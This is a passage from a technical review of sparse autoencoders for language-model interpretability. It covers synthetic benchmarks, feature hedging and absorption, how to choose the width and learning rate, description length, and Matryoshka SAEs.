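No latents died, even in the widest SAEs. Taken at face value, this meant the layer had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The combined losses fell sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, but no peak like the one in the synthetic data. The similarity between SAEs of different widths was low throughout, though somewhat higher along a narrow band of settings that may have continued beyond the widest SAE tested.

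The researchers listed many possible reasons. The SAEs might have been too narrow or not fully trained. The synthetic data might have had too little superposition, the wrong correlations, or too small a difference between common and rare features. Real activations might also contain noise, and a real feature might be spread over a range of directions rather than just one. Each explanation would require a different correction, and the researchers couldn't tell from the plots which were correct. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many people read too much into it despite the caveats.

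In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, made the synthetic data harder by using eight times as many features as dimensions, instead of twice as many, and by making feature frequencies follow a power law. They also switched to an easier language model, a transformer with an internal width of 16 instead of 256. The plots for synthetic and real activations now looked much more alike, and the researchers very tentatively estimated 512 to 1,024 features in a layer of 64 neurons. They suspected that their earlier SAEs had been badly undertrained. But they had changed the data and the model together, so it's unclear which change improved the match. In a random sample of 31 latents, they marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to unrelated things, such as one that fired on both equations and words about the brain. They also stopped using the signal based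 on the losses.

The replication used a model of similar size, with 128 neurons in the layer under study, and found a problem with averaging similarities. At a width of 512, most latents had a nearly identical partner in wider SAEs. At 2,048, most had no partner, and their best similarities were roughly 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give. Yet the 2,048-wide SAE had more well-matched latents in total. If 30% of latents have a similarity of 0.95 and 70% have 0.3, the mean is about 0.5, the same as if every latent were a mediocre match. Counting the latents above a threshold such as 0.9 distinguishes these two cases.

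On undertraining, the evidence was mixed. Similarity rose with longer training, but so slowly that the SAEs might never have converged fully. (Later work on larger language models compares runs that differ only in their random seed, which removes width as a complication.)

### SynthSAEBench

Most synthetic tests since then have been small, like the 50-feature experiment described earlier, and researchers have generated new data for each paper. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a much larger, shared test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and its generator includes several properties researchers expect language models to have.

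To select which features are present in each activation, the generator first draws one number per feature from a normal distribution. A feature is a candidate if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for a feature that should be present 5% of the time. The draws are correlated, so some pairs of features appear together more often than chance and others less often. The intended frequencies range from 40% for the most common feature down to 0.05%.

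The generator then uses a hierarchy to remove some candidates. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and each parent can have at most one child present at a time. Finally, the generator gives each remaining feature a strength, multiplies it by the feature's direction, and adds the results to a fixed offset.

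Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because, they argue, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features. The average activation contains 34 features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most common.

They trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Two of the types are new here. A Matryoshka SAE must be able to reconstruct the activation with only its first 128 latents, again with its first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general features first. A matching pursuit SAE picks its active latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before it picks the next. The benchmark's documentation gives the scores for two values of L0:

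| SAE type | F1, L0 20 | F1, L0 25 | MCC, L0 20 | MCC, L0 25 | Explained variance, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.827 | 0.835 |

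Explained variance is higher at an L0 of 25 for every SAE type, so it can't be used to find the best L0 here. It is no more useful for choosing a type, because matching pursuit has the highest explained variance but the lowest F1, and Matryoshka has the highest F1 but explains less variance than BatchTopK.

The better L0 also depends on which ground-truth score is used. For BatchTopK, JumpReLU and L1 SAEs, F1 is higher at an L0 of 20 and MCC is higher at 25, and these gaps are larger than the variation between seeds. Unlike MCC, F1 depends on when latents fire, and a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision. For BatchTopK the choice is fairly easy, because moving from 25 to 20 lowers MCC by 0.005 and raises F1 by 0.087. For L1 SAEs, the same move lowers MCC and raises F1 by about 0.02 each. Someone who wants to use latents as detectors would choose 20, while someone who wants the directions,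 for instance to add them to a model's activations, would choose 25.

F1 is higher at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though the SAE has about 25 features to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption. Suppose "dog" has the direction d and "golden retriever" adds the direction r, so that a golden retriever produces d + r. An SAE can learn a single golden retriever latent that points along d + r, and a dog latent that fires only for other breeds. It then reconstructs golden retrievers just as well with one fewer active latent. Because such an SAE needs fewer active latents than there are features, an L0 of 25 probably forces some latents to fire when they shouldn't. Even with full knowledge of the data, there are three candidates for the right L0: 34 for all features, 25 for the common ones, and about 20 for the best F1 from an ordinary SAE.

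Absolute scores are also easy to misread because the highest achievable score differs between metrics. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations, one per feature, reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain nearly all the information that the SAEs failed to extract. MCC has a lower ceiling because the SAEs have too few latents. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a decoder with 4,096 latents reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when it was given the true feature strengths instead of an encoder's estimates.

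### What carries over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how to set the generator's parameters. Nobody has measured how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or how deep their hierarchies go. They did match the length of the activations to a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For the amount of superposition, they chose an overlap similar to what an assumed billion features would cause in Gemma 2 2B.

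The best L0 on the benchmark can't serve as a recommendation for a real model, because the true L0 of 34 follows from the firing probabilities the designers chose. If they had chosen rarer features, it would have been lower.

Comparisons between SAE types may carry over to other data better than specific numbers do. The researchers varied the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, and each time Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents overall and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. When feature strengths varied widely, however, L1 SAEs had the best MCC, and for every type MCC rose while F1 fell. These tests show that the ranking of SAE types is fairly robust, but nearly all of them used an L0 of 25 or scaled it with the firing rates, so they leave open how the best L0 changes with the data.

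Varying the number of dimensions helps explain why reconstruction is a misleading measure. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions makes their directions overlap more. As expected, most SAEs then explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their MCC and F1 fell. They evidently use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance for most SAE types and slightly lowering F1.

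A method's failure on synthetic data is more informative than its success. The generator builds every activation from fixed linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. The same reasoning applies to the failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* described earlier. A method that succeeds may do so only because it suits that particular generator.

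In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the author had Anthropic's AI model Claude work on improving SAEs for the benchmark, with only occasional guidance. Within about two days, Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder, based on a 2010 paper, that refines its first guess over several steps. This encoder seemed to break on language models with the settings that worked on the benchmark, and with gentler settings the author couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. The author suspects that much of the gain comes from over-optimizing for one synthetic model and plans to test on a set of models with different properties. Anyone who tunes on synthetic data could do the same, because a setting that does best on only one generator probably depends on that generator's particular properties.

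There are also cases where the two kinds of test agree. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replaced the encoder with a procedure in which overlapping latents compete to explain the input. On synthetic data, it recovered directions better than ordinary SAEs, and its lead grew with superposition. On Gemma 2 2B, it also beat them at detecting known concepts with single latents. (The benchmark has a further use: Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SAEs trained on it to check the scores that people compute on language models.)

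### When the data fit more than one set of features

All these tests treat the generator's directions as the correct answer, but in simple cases the data may support a different answer equally well.

Suppose every input has one colour, red or blue, and one shape, circle or square. Red is stored as (1, 0), blue as (−1, 0), circle as (0, 1) and square as (0, −1). If colour and shape always have equal strength, a red circle of strength 1 is (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each combination, such as (0.71, 0.71) for a red circle, reconstructs the data as accurately as an SAE with a latent for each of the four features. The combination SAE uses one active latent per input instead of two and has a lower L1 penalty, as with the merged latent discussed earlier.

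In an experiment with data like this, only one of five SAEs learned any of the original directions. It is hard to call this an error, because four combination features, one per input, would have generated the same activations. But a latent for "red circle" has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "red" and with "circle", so MMCS would count the SAE as a partial failure.

The researchers then let the two strengths vary independently between 0 and 1, expecting the original features to stand out more. The SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly, because the combinations still have a slightly lower L1 penalty. For strengths a and b, using the original directions, the latent values sum to a + b, which averages 1. Using the combined directions, they sum to √2 times the larger of a and b. The larger strength averages 2/3, so this sum averages about 0.94.

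This time the data contain evidence for the original features. The activations fill a square evenly, so knowing the colour coordinate doesn't help predict the shape coordinate. Coordinates along the diagonals are dependent, because a point near a corner on one diagonal has almost no room to vary along the other. We could therefore identify the original directions by looking for independent coordinates, but the L1 penalty doesn't measure independence.

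When an input has only a colour or only a shape, a feature of strength a has a penalty of a with its own latent and √2 times a with the combined latents. By this calculation, the original features have the lower total penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. In a test where 75% did, SAEs found the original directions more often but still not reliably. Since the penalty no longer favoured combinations, the remaining failures suggest that training got stuck. Changing the learning rate and the L1 coefficient did not consistently improve the results.

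These examples are extreme because they have only four features in two dimensions, and the 2022 study recovered hundreds of features without this trouble. But a similar question arises from the hierarchy in SynthSAEBench. If d and r have equal strength and are at right angles, the benchmark gives a latent along d + r a similarity of only 0.71 to the retriever feature, even though a person might find the latent more natural than that feature.

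### Partial ground truth in real networks

Some real networks perform tasks where people know at least part of what the network must keep track of. Board games are the clearest case, because anyone can work out what is on each square from the list of moves. They can then check, for example, whether a latent fires exactly when a particular square holds a knight. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for SAEs trained on board-game models, using concepts that ranged from the contents of single squares to simple strategic patterns.

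Scoring an SAE against human-chosen concepts on a trained network's activations requires no guess about feature frequencies or superposition. However, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) object in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the model may not compute with those concepts. For example, a board-game model might represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. An SAE that found the model's own concept would then score lower.

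Makelov and colleagues instead used a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from these attributes. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. A sentence's activation is approximately the overall average plus the directions for its three attributes.

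They first checked that this dictionary was good enough to use as a standard. One test replaces the model's activations with the approximations and measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct name. The unmodified model prefers it by about 3.3 in log-probability, so a drop to 3.0 would give a score of 0.91. Another test removes the approximated part and checks that the preference disappears. A third edits one attribute, for example by subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for another name, and checks that the model's answer changes accordingly. The same tests work for an SAE, which can score well without using the same directions as the reference dictionary. An SAE is therefore not penalized for splitting up the same information in a different but equally useful way.

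Some newer SAE types, such as Gated and TopK SAEs, edited attributes nearly as well as the reference dictionary when trained on sentences from the task. Training on task sentences is easier than training on general text, which is the usual practice. SAEs trained on general text also had interpretable latents for the task.

Such a test is useful for choosing hyperparameters because one can run it on the model of interest and compare candidate widths or values of L0 by how well they support the edits. But it covers very little of the model. One can't tell from three attributes of one sentence pattern whether an SAE has the right width for everything else the layer represents, and identifying the attributes for each new task takes considerable work. The choice of attributes also matters. Makelov and colleagues tried others and found none that did better. One alternative set was more flexible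 in principle, but the directions it produced largely recombined into the original ones.

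## Choosing the width

Researchers have trained SAEs with from 30 latents to 34 million, without knowing how many features a layer held. As Bricken and colleagues widened their SAEs, they kept finding latents that fired on rarer and rarer things. They took this as a sign that they had not found all the layer's features.

Reconstruction error doesn't show when to stop widening either, because it keeps falling even when there is nothing left to find.

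### Why reconstruction keeps improving

A wider SAE can copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents unused, so its lowest possible error at a given L0 is never higher than the narrower one's. It is usually lower, because the extra latents can specialise in particular inputs. An extra latent can also point along a combination of two other latents' directions and replace them both, like the "red circle" latent earlier. This lowers both the L1 penalty and L0, whether or not the network has a feature in that direction.

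Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that with enough latents, the L1 loss has a minimum in which each activation has its own latent, except that activations on the same ray from the decoder bias can share one. With fewer latents, adding another can lower the loss whenever the reconstruction of at least one activation is off by a distance of more than λ/2. Among billions of activations, some will probably have errors that large at any practical width. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure at all.

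Finite SAEs show the same effect. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two clusters to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

### Too narrow: feature hedging

One might hope that an SAE with fewer latents than the layer has features learns some features cleanly and ignores the rest. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a small SAE gives a coarser summary of the same features, which would make the "correct" number of latents less important than it seems.

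Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a latent also picks up parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. They call this feature hedging. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no biases, and the data have two perpendicular features, each with strength 1. Feature 1 appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 on that 10%, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards feature 2 lowers the error to 0.07. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same kind of mixing when L0 is too low, but changing L0 can't help in this example because feature 2 has no latent.

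A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this example either. Feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often. When feature 2 sometimes appeared alone but was still positively correlated with feature 1, a strong enough penalty did remove the mixing. With a negative correlation, the latent picked up a negative component of feature 2, and the penalty had no effect. With no correlation, the latent was clean and the decoder bias absorbed the average amount of feature 2. SAEs with two latents learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases, so the missing latent caused the mixing.

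To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If an old latent had been partly representing a feature that lacked its own latent, its decoder direction should change along a new latent's direction once the new latent learns that feature. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried. Changing L0 had much less effect.

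Some of that decline may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE of 128 latents 50% wider, but widens one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, so most of the old latents have no new latent close enough to affect them. A single case is easier to interpret. When the researchers added one latent to an SAE of 8,192, the new latent fired on style sheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", the attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets.

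### Too wide: splitting and absorption

Widening an SAE gives missing features their own latents, but it also splits existing latents into several, which is called feature splitting. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, one of 512 latents fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Three latents fired on it at a width of 4,096, and many more did at 16,384.

Some splits reveal real distinctions. Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters, one fired mostly on digits, and the third, which the researchers could not explain at first, fired on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The digit latent also had a distinct effect on the model's predictions. It made another digit less likely to come next, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

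Other splits look arbitrary. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small where at least ten latents divided up a single yes-or-no property, the order of two names in a sentence. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no visible theme. Splitting alone is therefore weak evidence that the narrower SAE was missing something.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent survives and appears to work. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that fires on words starting with S, in a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. It detects these words with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent is, but it fires about five times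 as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

The model uses this contribution. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off made almost no difference. Checking only the inputs on which the general latent fires would not reveal the problem, which is that it fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

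This happens because one active latent can represent what would otherwise take two, which lowers the L1 penalty, as in the earlier dog and golden retriever example. Dorrell proves that an optimal solution for the L1 loss never contains a latent that fires only when another latent is active. A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that both fire on labradors therefore can't coexist at the optimum, however wide the SAE is. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents and found none that violated the pairwise form of this condition.

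Hedging and absorption differ in ways that help to tell them apart:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Source | reconstruction error | pressure towards fewer or smaller latent values |
| Latents | only one of the two features has one | both features have one |
| Relation between the features | any correlation | one appears only with the other |
| Effect on the general latent | encoder row and decoder direction both change | encoder row changes, decoder direction stays correct |
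| Gets worse when the SAE is | narrower | wider |

The two problems respond to width in opposite ways, so there may be no width that avoids both. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 35%, rising with width and sparsity. Those rates come from one spelling task and depend on hand-set thresholds, so they are better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many latents fail to fire when they should.

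### What scaling curves can say

The most extensive study of width is by Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations, the largest with 16 million latents. They fitted a formula for the error at width n with k active latents, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

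For k = 32, this simplifies to about 1.49/n^0.163 + 0.20. The predicted error is 0.51 at a width of 16,384, 0.47 at 32,768 and 0.45 at 65,536. Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the first term.

If a layer had a fixed number of equally common features, the curve should flatten once each feature had a latent. This curve has no such bend. There may always be rarer features to find, with each doubling of the width picking up a less common group. But endlessly splitting the same features could also produce a smooth curve, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the error alone.

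The constant 0.20 doesn't help find the right width either. It estimates the error that would remain with 32 active latents no matter how wide the SAE became. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this error may be unstructured noise in the activations.

Before training a wider SAE, researchers can use the curves to predict how much it would reduce the error. A run whose error is well above the curve probably has a training problem. The curves also show that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same k, so a width that worked on a small model is a poor guide for a large one.

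In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, wider SAEs generally did better on three measures besides error: whether they had latents for known concepts, whether their latents had simple explanations, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. Results were more mixed on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks by Karvonen and colleagues that Shi and colleagues summarise. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for all seven SAE types, but made absorption worse for all except Matryoshka SAEs.

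### Description length

Gao and colleagues also point out that comparing errors across widths isn't fair. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, so it can convey more information with the same number of active latents and reach a low error more easily. One remedy is to count that information.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each activation, the sender names the active latents and gives their values. With width D and B bits per value, the description length is at most about

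DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Naming one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits. An SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value therefore needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs only one active latent, but naming it takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The best width is somewhere between these extremes.

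Now compare two hypothetical SAEs, with 8 bits per value:

| Width | L0 | Bits to name the active latents | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 266 | 256 | 522 |
| 32,768 | 24 | 281 | 192 | 473 |

The formula gives higher totals, 640 and 552 bits, because it also includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents, which carries no information. The table counts only the possible sets of latents. The wider SAE needs fewer bits either way, because the 64 bits it saves on values exceed the extra bits needed to name latents from a longer list.

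This comparison is meaningful only if both SAEs reconstruct about equally well. Otherwise it would favor an SAE that encodes almost nothing, since the narrower SAE needs just 20 bits with one active latent. To see how close the errors must be, suppose the receiver also needs a correction for whatever the SAE missed, and that the missed part resembles random noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions. An error r times as large then adds about 384 × log₂ r bits, so an error only 9% higher would cancel the wider SAE's 49-bit advantage.

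Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore choose an acceptable error first and train SAEs of different widths that meet it. They round the latent values as coarsely as that error allows, then pick the SAE whose rounded values need the fewest bits. This avoids the problem with Bricken and colleagues' information measure, which they used to compare runs with different errors.

On images of handwritten digits, the method gave a sensible result. The latents of wide, very sparse SAEs resembled whole digits from the dataset, while those of narrow, dense SAEs resembled small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

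Description length can also limit splitting. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs, so they occur together on 1%. An SAE can use two latents, or three that never fire together: "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But its description is slightly longer, at 0.954 bits per input instead of 0.938. If the features instead occur together on 5% of inputs, and each is still present on 10%, the three-latent version is shorter, at 0.859 bits instead of 0.938.

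In that last case, the data still come from two features, but the shortest description uses three latents. The criterion selects an efficient code, which may not be the one the network uses. The minimum can also change with the acceptable error, and finding it requires training many SAEs to the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the full search only on the digit images, so how well it works for language models is an open question.

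### Matryoshka SAEs

One way to avoid committing to a single width is to train several at once, one inside another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of nested SAEs:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α·L_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and m takes several values up to the full width.

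This penalizes general latents that fail to fire on specific cases. Suppose the smallest SAE has a "dog" latent but none for golden retrievers, and a golden retriever produces the activation d + r, where d and r are orthogonal unit vectors. If the dog latent doesn't fire because a retriever latent further down the list covers the case, the smallest SAE reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the dog latent fires along d.

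Bussmann and colleagues found such gaps in ordinary SAEs with widths from 30 to 10,000, trained on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On synthetic data with parent and child features, a Matryoshka SAE kept its parent latents active where an ordinary SAE of the same width did not. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. As width increased, their scores on practical tasks often held steady or improved, while other SAEs' scores fell.

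However, the inner SAEs are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. In the golden retriever example, tilting the dog latent towards r lowers the inner error below 1. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested SAE its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights can make the two roughly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B they used nested widths of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, and gave each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This SAE scored better than both an equally weighted version and an ordinary SAE on three of the measures they tried. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

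Anyone training a Matryoshka SAE still has to choose a full width and a set of inner widths. Shi and colleagues add that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, which doesn't show that the model uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the latents can still differ between training runs and between sparsity levels.

### A working rule

The compute budget should set the maximum width, and the next step is to look for signs of trouble below it. Doubling the width roughly doubles the computation per token. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents, so each doubling about triples the total training compute. Going from 4,096 latents to 131,072 would take about 300 times as much compute.

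The amount of data also limits the width. On average, each latent fires (number of inputs × L0 / width) times during one pass through the data. *ELROND* (2026), which applied SAEs to an image-generating model, used 50,000 inputs and an L0 of 32, so each latent fired about 780 times on average at a width of 2,048, but only 24 times at 65,536, which is more latents than inputs. The share of latents that ever fired fell from 73% to 14%, but the number that fired rose from 1,497 to 9,228, so a large unused share doesn't by itself show that the extra width was worthless.

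Within these limits, a reasonable search tries three widths, each about four times the last, and adjusts L0 for each because the best value can shift with width. These signs suggest that an SAE is too narrow:

- After adding a few dozen latents and training further, many old decoder directions change along those of the new latents. Some change is normal even at 65,536, so the comparison between widths matters more than the amount.
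- Latents for one concept also respond to, or write, parts of concepts that often accompany it.

Other signs suggest that it is too wide:

- For concepts that are easy to label, such as first letters or female names, the general latent misses more cases than it did at the previous width, and specific latents fire in the gaps.
- New latents divide an old one into groups of inputs that nobody can describe.
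- At equal reconstruction error, the description length has started to rise.
- The share of dead latents jumps.

The last sign has some support from small studies of non-language models. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested four widths on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. When the width increased from 1,280 to 2,560 latents, the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 23.5%, and agreement with clinically relevant data fell from 0.756 to 0.700. But the score for how faithfully the latents explained the model's predictions peaked earlier, at 640 latents. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studied models that outline structures in medical images, chose the middle of three widths because the narrowest had overly broad latents and the widest had many dead ones.

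Dead latents can also result from the training method, so they are a reason to check the training before reducing the width. One SAE with 34 million latents had only 12 million alive after training, a far larger loss than Gao and colleagues had with a 16-million-latent SAE. A lack of dead latents is also weak evidence about the width, as Conjecture's 2022 test on a language model showed. Some excess width may be harmless. On the synthetic data in Conjecture's study, widths up to eight times the number of features did no harm.

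Signs from both lists often appear at the same width, and then the choice depends on what the SAE is for. Someone who wants to detect broad concepts without gaps should take the narrower candidate or a Matryoshka SAE. Someone looking for rare, specific concepts needs the widest SAE the data can support, and should check several related latents before concluding that a concept is absent.

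## Choosing the learning rate and length of training

The width and sparsity coefficient affect which SAE has the lowest loss, while the learning rate affects only how close training gets to it. Two runs with the same data, width and sparsity setting minimise the same function, so the one with the lower loss on held-out data is better optimised. Anthropic's researchers note in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* that once they have chosen a loss, they can treat SAE training as a standard machine-learning problem.

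A lower loss doesn't mean the autoencoder has learned the right features. When L0 is too low, for example, a better learning rate only makes it mix features more completely.

### Comparing runs at the same L0

Reconstruction error is enough to rank runs of TopK SAEs with the same k. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs with the same λ, the fair comparison is reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, without any auxiliary loss for dead latents. Reconstruction error alone can be misleading here because L0 can differ between runs with the same λ.

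In one example from Anthropic, training half as many latents for twice as long cut L0 by 30% while changing the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%. By comparison, in the company's runs on a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 cut L0 from 82 to 33 and raised the normalised error from 0.095 to 0.163. At that rate, a 30% cut in L0 would normally raise the error by about 24%.

One solution is to train SAEs with two or three values of λ at each learning rate and estimate the error at a common L0. A straight line on logarithmic axes between the two runs above gives an error of about 0.128 at an L0 of 50. Gao and colleagues interpolated in this way for SAE types that can't set L0 exactly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead accepts any run within 15% of the target L0. This tolerance is loose for comparing learning rates, because with the same slope, runs at opposite ends of the range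 would differ by about 20% in error.

### Signs that the rate is too high or too low

Nearly all SAE code uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at each update, regardless of the gradient's size.

If the learning rate is too high, the loss may spike, diverge, or fall quickly and then level off higher than it would at a lower rate. Latents also die, because an update can push an encoder row so far that its latent no longer fires on any input.

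Latents that fire rarely are especially at risk of dying. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) explain in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the Adam optimizer's running averages go stale while a latent is inactive, so its next firing can cause an oversized update. With Adam's usual settings, one firing after a long inactive period can move each weight by up to 32 times the learning rate over the next few dozen updates. A row of 768 weights could then move a distance of up to 0.26 at a learning rate of 0.0003, or up to 0.88 at 0.001, which is nearly the row's whole length if that length is 1. SparseAdam, a variant that updates the averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient, substantially reduced such deaths in earlier work.

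If the learning rate is too low, the loss is still falling smoothly when training ends, and many decoder directions are still changing. Reconstruction can be fairly good anyway, as it was for the SAEs described earlier whose decoder directions were constrained to stay near their random starting values.

A count of dead latents misses those that still fire, but very rarely and without an interpretable meaning. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fired and often found two clusters, for example around one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all latents in the first cluster were interpretable and almost none in the second. Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* suggests that the L1 penalty suppressed the latents in the second cluster before they learned a useful direction. Longer training makes more of them stop firing entirely, so a rising count of dead latents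 late in a run isn't always a bad sign.

### Warmup and decay

Warmup raises the learning rate from zero over the first few hundred or thousand updates, which prevents large steps while the latents still point in random directions. Decay lowers the rate towards the end of training so that the weights can settle.

Published tests give little support for decaying the learning rate. Bricken and colleagues found that decay didn't improve performance, and Gao and colleagues found that it didn't consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge. Gao's group used a constant rate and kept a running average of the weights, which let them use slightly higher rates. They noticed anecdotally that lowering the rate reduced the number of dead latents in some SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends a linear decay to zero over the last 20% of training, but the researchers hadn't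 extensively tested each choice in their recipe.

Learning rate decay takes no extra compute, but it makes convergence harder to judge. The loss curve always flattens as the learning rate approaches zero, so a flat ending is not evidence that the SAE has finished learning. Comparing the result with a longer run that has its own decay at the end is a better test.

Many recipes also warm up the sparsity coefficient, so that latents can learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. Anthropic's 2024 recipe does this over the first 5% of training, and its 2025 recipe does it over the whole run. With the longer warmup, the loss function changes at every update, so a checkpoint from halfway through isn't comparable with a finished SAE.

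### How researchers chose the rate

Bricken and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of updates together. Lower rates gave a lower loss and more latents in the interpretable cluster, but only with enough updates. A short pilot run therefore tends to favour a rate that is too high for the full run. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget.

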